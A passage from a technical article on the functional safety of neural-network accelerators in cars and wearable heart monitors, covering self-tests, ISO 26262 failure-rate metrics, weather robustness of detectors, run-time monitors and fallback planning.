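| MobileNetV3 | 1.13% | 8.6% | 12.0% |

The checker's overall accuracy was 89.7% to 96.4%, but half of its test cases were errors. In a car, flips that change a decision are extremely rare, so almost every alarm would be false. At 30 frames per second, even the lowest false alarm rate in the table would mean about 2,800 false alarms an hour, too many for the car to brake for each one. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the inference, which seems practical if the chip can do this within a frame or so. They tested only classifiers, and an object detector would need a different checker because it outputs a varying number of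 boxes.

### Periodic self-test

A self-test gives the hardware a task with a known answer. Many chips have built-in logic that feeds test patterns directly into the circuits and checks the responses, usually when the car starts. These tests can be very thorough, but they interrupt normal operation.

Software can also test the accelerator between its normal tasks. Likhopoy, Park and colleagues developed such a test for an accelerator that Samsung built into a car chip (*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*). The accelerator processes prepared data, and a processor compares a checksum of the result with the stored correct one. A timer reports a fault if the accelerator hangs. To measure the share of faults the test detects, the engineers used emulation hardware to simulate circuits stuck at 0 or 1.

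The first version of the test detected only 36.7% of the faults in one of the main computing blocks, but after four rounds of improvement it detected 90.3%. Input values near the middle of the number range worked better than extreme values, which pushed the results to the limits of the range and hid the effect of a stuck bit. In another block, a test based on the normal driving software detected only 38% of the faults, so a chip that runs its usual tasks without trouble may still have many undetected defects.

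The accelerator's final coverage was 91.49%, just above the engineers' goal of 91.21%, but this figure counts faults they judged harmless as covered. For the main computing blocks, the reported coverage was 96.4%, but the test detected only 81.5% of the listed faults. The rest of the 96.4% were faults that could not affect the result, such as those in debugging circuits, and the engineers classified some of these by expert judgement.

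Another kind of self-test runs the network on selected images. Murphy describes a study by Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas that used the images the network classified with the least confidence, because a small error is enough to change their classification. The researchers injected faults that made the accelerator misclassify 5% of images. Ten randomly chosen images revealed 25% of these faults, and the ten images with the lowest confidence revealed all of them. The networks in the study were small, most with only ten classes, so the method may need more images for a network that processes street scenes.

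Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the test to a single image for accelerators that compute inside their memory. They adjust the image until the output scores of a fault-free network have a mean $\mu$ of 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1. In operation, the chip runs this image from time to time and calculates

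$$D = \log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

$D$ is zero if the scores still have the original mean and spread, and it grows as either changes. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1.1$, for example, $D$ is about 0.011, well above the thresholds of 0.0001 or less that Ahmed and Tahoori tried. The test image takes up only 0.0123 megabytes.

The method detected every simulated chip with more damage but missed some with fewer faults. It detected more of these with a lower threshold, but in a real chip, harmless temperature changes might then also trigger false detections. The method also needs at least about 20 output classes to estimate the mean and spread reliably, so it is unsuitable for a heart monitor that distinguishes only a few rhythms.

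The 100% coverage in these image tests is not the diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 requires. Ahmed and Tahoori reached 100% for most networks when at least 0.05% of the weight bits had flipped, which is about 47,000 bits in one of the smaller networks. A single stuck bit would be much harder to find but could still be dangerous if it affected every frame.

### How often a self-test must run

In the worst case, a fault appears just after a test. The time until the next test, the duration of that test and the time for a safe response must together fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval was 0.32 seconds in the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out 1.5 seconds ahead of the car.

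If the accelerator runs one test image after every five camera frames, it must perform 36 inferences per second instead of 30. It then detects any fault that this image can reveal within about 0.2 seconds, which leaves 0.12 seconds for the response. If the test needs ten images, it takes about 1.7 seconds at this rate, which is far too long. Running all ten within 0.2 seconds would require 50 extra inferences per second, more than the 30 needed for the camera frames. A heart monitor for atrial fibrillation can run a test every few minutes, which adds little computation, because its alert can come an hour late.

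Even frequent self-tests miss most soft errors in the arithmetic. A flipped activation spoils one frame and is gone before the test begins. A flip in a stored weight can last long enough for a test image to reveal it, but only if the test uses the same stored weights. A test with its own data, like the one for the Samsung chip, would miss it. Self-tests therefore complement ECC, lockstep and checksums, which work continuously. They can also check these protections, since a broken comparator may otherwise go unnoticed for years.

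### Formulas for the remaining failure rate

The three hardware metrics of ISO 26262 follow from a few failure rates. Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate of each safety-related part. Let $\lambda_R$ be the rate of faults that can violate the safety goal directly, either because the part has no protection or because its protection misses them. Let $\lambda_L$ be the rate of latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) and latent-fault metric (LFM) are

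$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lambda_R}{\sum \lambda}, \qquad \text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lambda_L}{\sum (\lambda - \lambda_R)}.$$

The PMHF is approximately

$$\text{PMHF} \approx \sum \lambda_R + \frac{1}{2}\sum \lambda_L\,\lambda_M\,T,$$

where $\lambda_M$ is the rate of the faults that the broken protection should have caught and $T$ is the operating life. The factor of one half is there because a latent fault that appears at a random time is present for half the operating life on average.

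Engineers calculate these numbers in a table called an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). For each part of the chip, they list the ways it can fail and how often, and judge whether each failure could violate the safety goal. They then enter the protection and its coverage to get the remaining failure rate. Failure rates depend on how and where the car is used. The chipmaker Texas Instruments therefore includes settings for temperature, operating life and geographical location in its FMEDA spreadsheet, which is described alongside its *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021).

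Judging which failures are dangerous takes much of the work. *SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of calling a fault unsafe whenever it can change the output of its circuit block. A fault in a secondary counter, for instance, may reach the output but barely affect the main function. The paper's method uses a language model to extract requirements from the design documents and rate their importance. A formal checker then finds which requirements each fault breaks. Because a single rating may be unreliable, the model rates each requirement several times and the method takes the median. Engineers would still need to review these ratings, since one mistake could remove a dangerous fault from the failure-rate budget.

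### A worked budget for an accelerator

A hypothetical accelerator has 3,200 FIT in its memory, all of which could be dangerous without protection, and ECC covers 99.9% of them. Its logic has 200 FIT, of which 5% are dangerous.

| Part | Failure rate | Dangerous without protection | Coverage | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with ECC | 3,200 FIT | 3,200 FIT | 99.9% | 3.2 FIT |
| Logic without a checker | 200 FIT | 10 FIT | 0% | 10 FIT |
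| Total | 3,400 FIT | 3,210 FIT | | 13.2 FIT |

The single-point fault metric is

$$1 - \frac{13.2}{3{,}400} \approx 99.6\%,$$

which passes the ASIL D target of 99%. But the PMHF is at least 13.2 FIT and misses the target of 10 FIT. Most of the remaining rate comes from the logic, although it causes only 6% of the failures. If the engineers add a checker that catches 90% of the dangerous logic faults, the logic contributes 1 FIT and the total drops to 4.2 FIT. Improving the ECC instead could save at most 3.2 FIT, which would not be enough to meet the target.

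Faults in the protections add a little more. Suppose the ECC circuit has a failure rate of 10 FIT and nobody notices when it breaks. Over a life of 9,500 hours, the second term of the PMHF formula is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 10^{-8} \times 3.2 \times 10^{-6} \times 9{,}500 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour},$$

or 0.15 FIT. For a taxi that drives 16 hours a day for ten years, it is 0.93 FIT. A test of the ECC circuit at every start would make this term negligible. The chip should also report the errors it corrects, because a stuck bit that ECC silently corrects at every reading is itself a latent fault.

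The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If ECC covered only 99% of the memory faults, 32 FIT would remain in the memory alone, and the accelerator would fail both targets. The 90% assumed for the checker also needs evidence from faults in the logic. The checker by Cano-Páez and colleagues detected 91% to 95% of harmful errors in stored weights, which would not justify assuming 90% for the logic. Even 4.2 FIT is too much if the carmaker allots the accelerator only 1 of the 10 FIT for the whole safety goal.

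Published rates for memory vary widely. At Arm's upper limit of 50 FIT per megabyte, the example's 3,200 FIT corresponds to 64 megabytes, a plausible size for a large accelerator. Ko and colleagues give 5,600 FIT per device for HBM2, a type of stacked memory for data-centre chips, and 90 FIT for the newer HBM3. The HBM3 figure comes from a training run on 16,384 GPUs that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times in 54 days. That is about 3,400 FIT per GPU, so Ko and colleagues presumably count each GPU's memory as dozens of devices. This is the rate after error correction, whereas the example assumes only 3.2 FIT after correction. A GPU has far more memory than an edge chip, but the comparison shows that 99.9% coverage should not be taken for granted.

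Measurements in space can't substitute for measurements on the ground. Tedeschi and colleagues cite about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ flips per bit per day for memory in low Earth orbit, or roughly 175,000 FIT per megabyte.

### Why a chip can pass one metric and fail another

The single-point fault metric is a percentage, so it can worsen even when the remaining failure rate improves. If the engineers halve the memory in the version of the example accelerator without the checker, the remaining rate falls from 13.2 to 11.6 FIT, but the metric also falls, from 99.6% to 99.4%. This happens because removing well-protected memory leaves the unprotected logic with a larger share of the total fault rate.

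Texas Instruments' published figures for a transceiver, a small chip that connects a control unit to the car's data network, show the opposite pattern from the accelerator's.

| | Accelerator without checker (assumed) | Transceiver (published estimate) | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related failure rate | 3,400 FIT | 19.08 FIT | none |
| PMHF | 13.2 FIT | 3.67 FIT | below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | 99.6% | 80.75% | at least 99% |

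The transceiver seldom fails, but about a fifth of its failures could violate a safety goal directly, so its single-point metric would not meet even the 90% target for ASIL B. The carmaker can still use the transceiver by adding protections outside the chip, such as a check on each message.

The targets apply to all the hardware behind a safety goal combined. If the system consisted only of the transceiver and the accelerator with its checker, the PMHF would be about 7.9 FIT and the single-point metric 99.8%, so the system would meet both targets. Because the accelerator's memory is so large, the combined single-point metric would hide the transceiver's weakness, but the PMHF would still show it.

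Averaging can also hide a weak spot within one chip. In the Samsung accelerator, the self-test covered only 63% of the faults in the control block, but this barely affected the total because the block made up 2% of the failure rate. Engineers estimated that share from the number of transistors, so it does not reflect that a single control fault can corrupt thousands of values at once.

### ASIL decomposition and shared causes

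Splitting an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B channels is called ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 also permits one channel at ASIL C and the other at ASIL A. Decomposition is attractive for neural networks because developing a single network to ASIL D is difficult, but it is valid only if the two channels fail independently.

Suppose each channel is out of order in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both are out of order in one hour out of $10^8$. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and a shared fraction $\beta = 0.01$, the probability that both fail in a given hour is about

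$$p^2 + \beta p = 10^{-8} + 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The two channels then fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make joint failures only ten times rarer, rather than the hundred times expected of independent channels. To make shared failures as rare as coincidental ones, the engineers would have to reduce the fraction of failures that are shared to 0.01%.

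Two accelerators can fail together if they share a power supply, a clock, a cooling system or a file of incorrect weights. Separate power supplies and clocks remove some of these shared causes of failure. The one-cycle delay in Safe-NEureka reduces the effect of others, such as a brief voltage dip, but doesn't help if the chip overheats. A camera channel and a lidar channel have fewer hardware causes of failure in common.

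Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose decomposition within a single network. Separate branches would process the camera and lidar data, so the system could keep working if one sensor degraded. But the branches feed into a common representation, and a fault there would affect both. In the proposed implementation, software also converts the lidar data into a depth image and merges it with the camera image before the transformer processes them. The design may tolerate a dirty lens well, but it does not provide two independent channels. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work.

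The shared fraction is also difficult to measure, because channels that rarely fail will almost never fail together during a test. For random hardware faults, two channels can be worthwhile even if the estimate is rough. If two of the unprotected example accelerators, each with 13.2 FIT remaining, check each other and the car responds safely to any disagreement, a shared fraction of 1% leaves about 0.13 FIT and 10% leaves 1.3 FIT. Both figures are well below the 4.2 FIT of one accelerator with a checker, but two accelerators require twice the hardware and power.

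## Testing across operating conditions and planning the fallback

Engineers also have to find out in which conditions the network works well enough, because a second accelerator does not help if rain on the lens hides a pedestrian. They also have to plan what the device does when conditions get worse or a part fails.

### Writing down the conditions of use

A driving system's operational design domain describes the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, the manufacturer sets these limits, but the car must recognise them while driving and anticipate when it will leave them. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings and road type. If the car can measure rainfall, a limit such as "at most 4 millimetres of rain an hour" is better than "light rain", which is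 too vague for the car to check.

For the heart monitor, the description covers the intended patients and how they wear the device. A pacemaker changes the shape of the ECG. Dark skin and tattoos absorb more of the green light that many wrist sensors use, which weakens the signal, and a loose strap lets the sensor slide. Engineers turn each description into a test matrix, which lists the levels to test for each condition. These are simple examples:

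| Pedestrian detector | Levels | Heart monitor | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 (day, low sun, dusk, night) | Heart rhythm | 4 (normal, atrial fibrillation, extra beats, paced) |
| Rain or snow | 4 | Body position | 3 |
| Fog | 3 | Movement | 4 |
| Road type | 3 | Skin tone | 6 |
| Kind of pedestrian | 4 | Sensor contact | 3 |
| How much is hidden | 3 | Age group | 3 |
| Combinations | 1,728 | Combinations | 2,592 |

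Testing every combination ten times would take 17,280 drives for the car, and adding a condition with three levels, such as dirt on the lens, would triple that number. Some combinations, such as lying down while running, are impossible. Others fall outside the permitted conditions, which is one reason to start with a narrow operational design domain.

A common shortcut is to test every pair of levels instead of every combination. Four conditions with three levels each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair. However, these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are at specific levels.

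Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, studied such combinations with three vehicle detectors. They added artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 street photographs. Each condition had nine levels, so combining three conditions gave $9^3 = 729$ settings. A detector passed a setting if its F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections, was at least 0.65. When they varied one condition at a time, 5 of the 15 pairings of a detector with a condition included a failure. When they varied three conditions together, 19 of the 21 pairings of a detector with a set of conditions did. Some increase was inevitable because the larger tests include each condition on its own, but testing one condition at a time would have missed some failures. The detector that performed best in clear weather was the only one to fail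 in medium fog at the lowest light level, though it failed narrowly.

Li and colleagues also reduced the number of tests. A statistical model predicts the score at untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then tests the setting expected to most reduce uncertainty about the others. On average it stopped after 69 of the 729 settings, and in 188 of 190 runs it misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed at only six and thirteen settings, and the method missed one failing setting in each run. A sparse test plan can easily miss such small groups of failures.

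The measured limits apply only to the network that the engineers tested. When Li and colleagues judged one detector by limits measured on another, 34.5% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 1% when they used the detector's own limits. A manufacturer that replaces its network therefore has to repeat the tests.

### Pedestrian detection in bad weather and darkness

Artificial weather lets engineers change one condition while keeping the street the same, but it may not affect a network the way real weather does. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used real photographs. They trained five detectors on 12,424 images taken on clear days and tested them on images of weather that was not in the training data. The table shows how much the average precision for people fell, and the share of people found by YOLO11m, one of the better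 detectors.

| Condition | Test images | Loss of precision score, five detectors | People found by YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | | 55% |
| Snow | 496 | 1% to 11% | 47% |
| Fog | 490 | 9% to 13% | 45% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 21% to 27% | 42% |
| Night | 487 | 35% to 49% | 36% |

Of the boxes YOLO11m drew around people, 74% were correct at night and 75% by day. At night the detector mainly missed more people, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A carmaker would include night scenes in its training data, so its detector should lose less performance. The clear images came from a different collection than the others, so different cameras and streets may explain some of the loss.

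Lowering the detector's confidence threshold recovers some of the missed objects but adds many false detections. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of a detector so that it missed at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A car could not brake for all of these, so at night this detector would need better training or help from another sensor.

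Water on a camera lens can impair detection more than rain in the air. In a small test described in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), a detector found a pedestrian in every 10-second interval through a clear lens. In real rain the detection rate fell to 8.3%, and blowing air across the lens raised it only to 41.6%. The test covered too few scenes to give a general rate, but it shows why engineers should test the whole camera, including its housing and cleaning system.

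*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the height of the sun had the largest effects of the weather conditions it varied. Even with no rain, fog or cloud, a partly hidden object delayed detection enough to be potentially unsafe at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h).

### Heart monitoring during daily life

Many smartwatches check the heart rhythm only when the wearer is still. *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* compares these checks with continuous recordings from implanted monitors. The patients had undergone ablation, which destroys the heart tissue causing atrial fibrillation. The researchers simulated increasingly active patients by removing up to 75% of the watch's checks.

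| Method | Recurrences detected, no checks missed | Recurrences detected, 75% of checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, burden estimate | 82% | 71% |
| Apple Watch, irregular rhythm alert | 71% | 52% |
| Fitbit alert | 64% | 50% |

The loss is smaller than the share of missed checks, probably because long episodes span several checks. The simulation covers only missing readings, but movement can also distort a reading. *Clinical performance of an atrial fibrillation burden tracking algorithm* warns that this distortion may cause more false alarms in wrist devices.

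Accuracy figures often leave out the recordings that a device could not interpret. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden* combines six studies of 778 patients, mostly monitored in everyday life. The share of uninterpretable recordings ranged from 0% to 50.7%. If a monitor recognises 95% of cases in readable recordings but only half of all recordings are readable, it recognises fewer than half of all cases. The patients had a mean age of 66, and 90% had a history of atrial fibrillation, so the results are weak evidence of how well the devices would work for a healthy 30-year-old.

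A device with a poorer signal can still be the better choice if patients wear it for longer. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (2025) reports on a trial of textile electrodes, which patients can wear for up to two weeks. Noise and changes of clothing reduced the share of usable recordings to 82.4%, compared with 100% for a conventional 24-hour recorder. Yet the textile electrodes detected atrial fibrillation three times as often, because they recorded for longer.

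### When the deployed network differs from the tested one

Engineers usually train and first test a network on large computers with 32-bit numbers. They then quantize it to 8-bit integers and compile it into instructions for the edge chip, and either step can change the network's output.

Vergani, Utaegbulam and colleagues (2026), in *Physics at the Edge*, measured the effect on Google's Coral Edge TPU, the chip used in the neutron tests. They trained four networks to sort images of particle tracks into three classes. They quantized each network in two ways: by rounding its numbers after training, and by continuing training with simulated rounding so the network could adapt.

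| Network | Original accuracy | Rounded after training, on the chip | Trained with rounding, before compiling | Trained with rounding, on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 83.6% | 80.1% | 81.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 79.3% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 46.2% |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 80.2% | 33.3% | 53.9% | 33.4% |

With three classes, 33.3% accuracy is no better than guessing. DenseNet-169 still had 81.2% accuracy after quantization but lost 25 percentage points when Vergani and colleagues compiled it for the chip. Compilation should hardly change the results, and they could not find the cause because the compiler is proprietary. Losses on street scenes might be smaller or larger, but a result from before compilation is still weak evidence about the product, so engineers need to repeat the accuracy tests on the final chip with the final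 compiler version.

The software around the network can also differ. A camera's image processor reduces noise, adjusts brightness and sharpens edges, so an update to it can change every image that the network receives. The code that handles the network's output can also change the results. When Taylor and colleagues tried to reproduce a published detection method, they got different results. They concluded that the main difference most probably came from how the standard software rescales boxes when it processes several images together. To catch such problems, engineers can record raw sensor data, run it through both the test computer and the vehicle, and compare the final outputs.

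### Correct answers that arrive too late

The most accurate network in the Coral test, Inception V3, took about 40 milliseconds per image. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so this network could not keep up even on a cool chip.

A network that normally runs fast enough can become too slow when the chip overheats, because the chip lowers its clock speed to prevent damage (thermal throttling). Suppose a detector normally takes 25 milliseconds per frame, but the hot chip runs at 60% of its normal speed. Each frame then takes about 42 milliseconds, so the chip processes 24 frames per second while the camera delivers 30. If the software queues the waiting frames, after ten seconds it is processing an image that is two seconds old. At 40 km/h, the car has driven 22 metres since the camera took that image, so the detector's boxes may be correct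 for the image but useless for braking.

The software is safer if it discards waiting frames and always processes the newest one. In the example, the car then loses every fifth frame, but no result is more than about 75 milliseconds old. Each result should also include the time the camera took the image, so that the planning software can reject results that arrive too late.

Car chips normally go through a set of stress tests called AEC-Q100. Grade 2, for example, covers ambient temperatures from −40 °C to 105 °C, and the tests include running samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours. A chip that passes has survived the heat and stayed within its electrical limits, but it may still be too slow for a particular network. Engineers should therefore run the complete software in a climate chamber, with the chip in its final housing, and record the slowest inference times as well as the average.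 A heart monitor must also avoid burning the wearer. IEC 60601-1 generally limits parts that touch the skin for ten minutes or more to 43 °C, so the monitor may have to slow down long before its chip is at risk of overheating.

### Electromagnetic tests with automated driving active

Radio transmitters and power lines can disturb a car's electronics. UN Regulation No. 10 requires immunity tests, in which a laboratory exposes the vehicle to strong electromagnetic fields. If the car is stationary and its driving software is inactive during the test, the results give little evidence of whether the fields would disturb that software on the road.

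GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to keep the automated driving system running during the tests. If the system cannot run in a laboratory, for example because it needs a real road, the manufacturer may use another method with the approval authority's agreement. A revision a week later added a table of test conditions for active automated driving and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, added sensor performance to the functions under test. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists the amendment among the proposals for a UN vote in June.

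GlobalAutoRegs reports that at the end of June the Netherlands asked for an exposure at each frequency long enough to observe all effects. The Netherlands gave an example in which a problem between 745 and 755 MHz called for additional tests around that band and at 375 and 1,500 MHz. Exposure time matters for a neural network because a short exposure might corrupt a few frames that the tracker can fill in, while a longer one could make the car lose track of a pedestrian. The laboratory also needs to show the car a pedestrian during the exposure, because a failed detector and a working one in an empty room can both output no boxes.

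### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Tests cannot cover every street and patient, so engineers add monitors that detect signs of trouble during use. A monitor could use the network's own confidence score, but that score can be very misleading. In one night scene, a detector tested by Li and colleagues labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

Many classifiers calculate confidence with the softmax function. With two classes whose raw scores are $a$ and $b$, the confidence in the first is

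$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

If the scores are 8 and 1, the confidence is 0.999. The confidence depends only on the difference between the scores, so it does not show whether the image resembles anything in the training data. An unusual image can also produce larger scores than normal. If both scores double, to 16 and 2, the confidence rises to 0.999999 without any more evidence about the object.

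Engineers can correct confidence scores that are systematically too high by comparing them with how often the network is right. The YOLO detectors in the study by Mahin and colleagues already had reliable scores, with an average error below 0.03 in every kind of weather. But a detector scores only the boxes it draws, so even if its scores are perfect, the car gets no warning from them when the detector misses a pedestrian completely.

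### Run-time monitors and their error rates

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, and the network's latency and outputs. The simplest monitors check input quality and can detect a black image, a frozen camera or an electrode that has lost contact with the skin.

A quality check can reject useful data. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes an early study of a watch strap that records an ECG. The device could not classify 57 of 169 recordings, about a third. Heart specialists who examined these recordings recognised every case of atrial fibrillation, with a specificity of 80%.

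Other monitors measure how much an input differs from the training data. This helps when a camera suddenly faces snow, but it predicts missed pedestrians poorly, because detectors miss many small or partly hidden people in familiar scenes and often work well in unfamiliar ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested three such methods as filters that reject doubtful images. They set each filter to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people without a filter and only 65.1% to 65.5% in the images that the filters accepted.

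Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor specifically to predict when the detector would miss people. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose image network and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. In rain, snow and fog, where a car would most need the monitor, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also requires running a second large network, and the researchers did not measure how long that takes.

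Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on 6,019 frames of real traffic. In 918 of them, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. Their monitor follows statistics of the detector's internal values over several frames. Engineers can make it catch more of the misses, but it then also flags more of the frames without one:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it flags |
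|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, only about 22% of the alarms would be correct. The detector's confidence score was worse than guessing, probably because frames with many objects contain both more misses and more high scores. A monitor with these error rates could make the car drive more cautiously, but it cannot justify an emergency stop.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run several networks and measure how much they disagree, as *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* does. This takes several times as much computation as running one network, and networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

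Cross-checks between sensors avoid part of this problem. If lidar measures a solid object in the car's path and the camera network detects an empty road, a simple rule can trigger braking without identifying the object. The car will sometimes brake for steam or a plastic bag, and heavy rain can disturb both sensors. The design must also keep the two results separate long enough to compare them. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a transformer can weigh the sensors against each other internally, somewhat like a voting circuit. But their proposed network does not report disagreements as a voting circuit would, so the car's other systems would not be alerted that one sensor had failed.

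Rules can also check the car's planned path. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a method by Stahl and Diermeyer that calculates every place other road users could reach and checks whether the path is still safe. The calculation is easier to verify than a neural network, but it cannot include a pedestrian no sensor has detected.

### From a fault to a stopped car

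When a monitor or self-test finds a problem, the device needs a fallback. A fail-safe system may switch off because losing its function is safe. Automatic braking in a car with a driver is fail-safe, since the driver can still brake. A fail-operational system must keep working, at least for a while. A driverless car in moving traffic needs to be fail-operational because it has no driver to steer it to a safe place.

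Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when its neural network accelerator develops a permanent fault. A self-test after every five frames detects the fault within 0.2 seconds. If the car then makes a fallback stop, the European Commission's rules say it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

| Step | Time since the fault | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The self-test reveals the fault | 0.2 s | 2.2 m |
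| The car confirms the fault and orders a stop | 0.3 s | 3.3 m |
| The brakes begin to act | 0.4 s | 4.4 m |
| Braking reaches 4 m/s² | 0.7 s | 7.7 m |
| The car is stationary | 3.3 s | 21.5 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 16.7 metres ahead at the moment of the fault, the car does not stop in time. The rules permit harder braking after a severe failure, and at 6 m/s² the car stops after 16.4 metres, just before the pedestrian. A car that has lost its only pedestrian detector would therefore have to brake this hard even on an empty road.

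With a second computer that can still detect pedestrians, the car can brake gently or drive on for a minute to find a safe place to stop. If the second computer has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance that it fails within that minute is about one in 60 million, provided it was working beforehand and the first fault did not affect it. The backup can therefore be much simpler than the main system, as long as it can handle a short drive at low speed.

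Bad weather usually gives the car more time to respond than a fault does. The car can slow down before it reaches the limit of its operational design domain, so it does not need to detect people from as far away. Slowing from 40 to 20 km/h, for example, cuts the emergency stopping distance from about 13 metres to 4. If conditions still exceed the limit, the European Commission's rules require the car to stop safely. It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

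### The harm done by needless stops

A stopped car can still be unsafe. Another vehicle may hit it from behind, it may block an ambulance, and its passengers may get out into traffic. Weather makes this worse because a sudden storm can stop all the driverless cars in a city at once, while a fault usually stops only one. An operator can reduce the risk by refusing new trips when the forecast is bad and letting cars finish their current trips slowly.

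Engineers can prevent some needless stops by requiring a problem to persist before the car reacts. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for automated parking, a car need not stop if it only appears to leave its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error. A car might also slow down when rainfall reaches 4 millimetres an hour and speed up again only after ten minutes below 2 millimetres an hour, so that it doesn't switch back and forth. The wait before the car reacts to a problem has to stay within the fault-tolerant time interval, so this method suits weather better than a failed pedestrian detector.

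Where engineers set a threshold also depends on how they weigh the two kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues let the user choose a number $\lambda$, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If a detected box is a real object with probability $p$, ignoring it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$, and accepting it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The detector should therefore keep the box if

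$$p \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the detector keeps every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. The rule makes the trade-off explicit, but a single value of $\lambda$ is too simple for a car. Needless braking delays the car by a few seconds on an empty street, but it could kill someone on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

### Fallback for the heart monitor

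A monitor for occasional atrial fibrillation can usually be fail-safe, as long as the wearer knows when it is not working, but one for someone at risk of ventricular fibrillation has to keep working or get help quickly. Either monitor can respond in three main ways when its output may be unreliable.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "No reading" | The signal is poor for a short time and the patient is at low risk | The wearer takes it for a normal result |
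| Alarm | The rhythm may be dangerous, or a high-risk patient is without monitoring | Frequent false alarms, which the wearer learns to ignore |
| Clinician review | The recording is doubtful but can wait | Delay and too much work for the clinic |

A monitor that reports "no reading" must also record how long it went without one. In the smartwatch simulation using Apple's rhythm alert, 66.8% of patients appeared free of arrhythmia after a year when the watch missed no checks. That figure rose to 75.1% when the watch missed 75% of checks, although the patients were no healthier. A report to the doctor should therefore state how many hours the monitor could get a reading.

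An alarm works best when the wearer can do something about it, such as pressing a loose electrode back on. If the monitor sounds an alarm for every brief disturbance at night, the wearer may take it off and lose all protection. False alarms about heart rhythm can lead to anxiety, unnecessary tests and treatment with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The monitor could show a silent message for a short gap in the signal and sound an alarm only if the gap lasts, with a much shorter delay for high-risk patients.

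There is good evidence that clinicians can improve on the algorithm. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* pooled many studies and found that algorithms had 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity. People who read the same kind of recording reached 96% and 95%, although they found 3% of recordings difficult to read. The monitor should therefore store recordings it cannot classify instead of deleting them.

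However, clinicians need time for this work. If 10,000 wearers each send one doubtful recording a day and each recording takes a minute to read, the clinic needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Review is also far too slow when the monitor detects possible ventricular fibrillation, so the alarm has to call for help immediately and the doctor can examine the recording afterwards.

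## Working out how much evidence a low failure rate needs

Engineers can test a system for a long time without seeing a dangerous failure and still not know whether it meets its failure-rate limit. A detector that fails once in 100,000 hours fails a hundred times as often as one that fails once in ten million hours, but both will probably get through 10,000 hours of testing without a failure.

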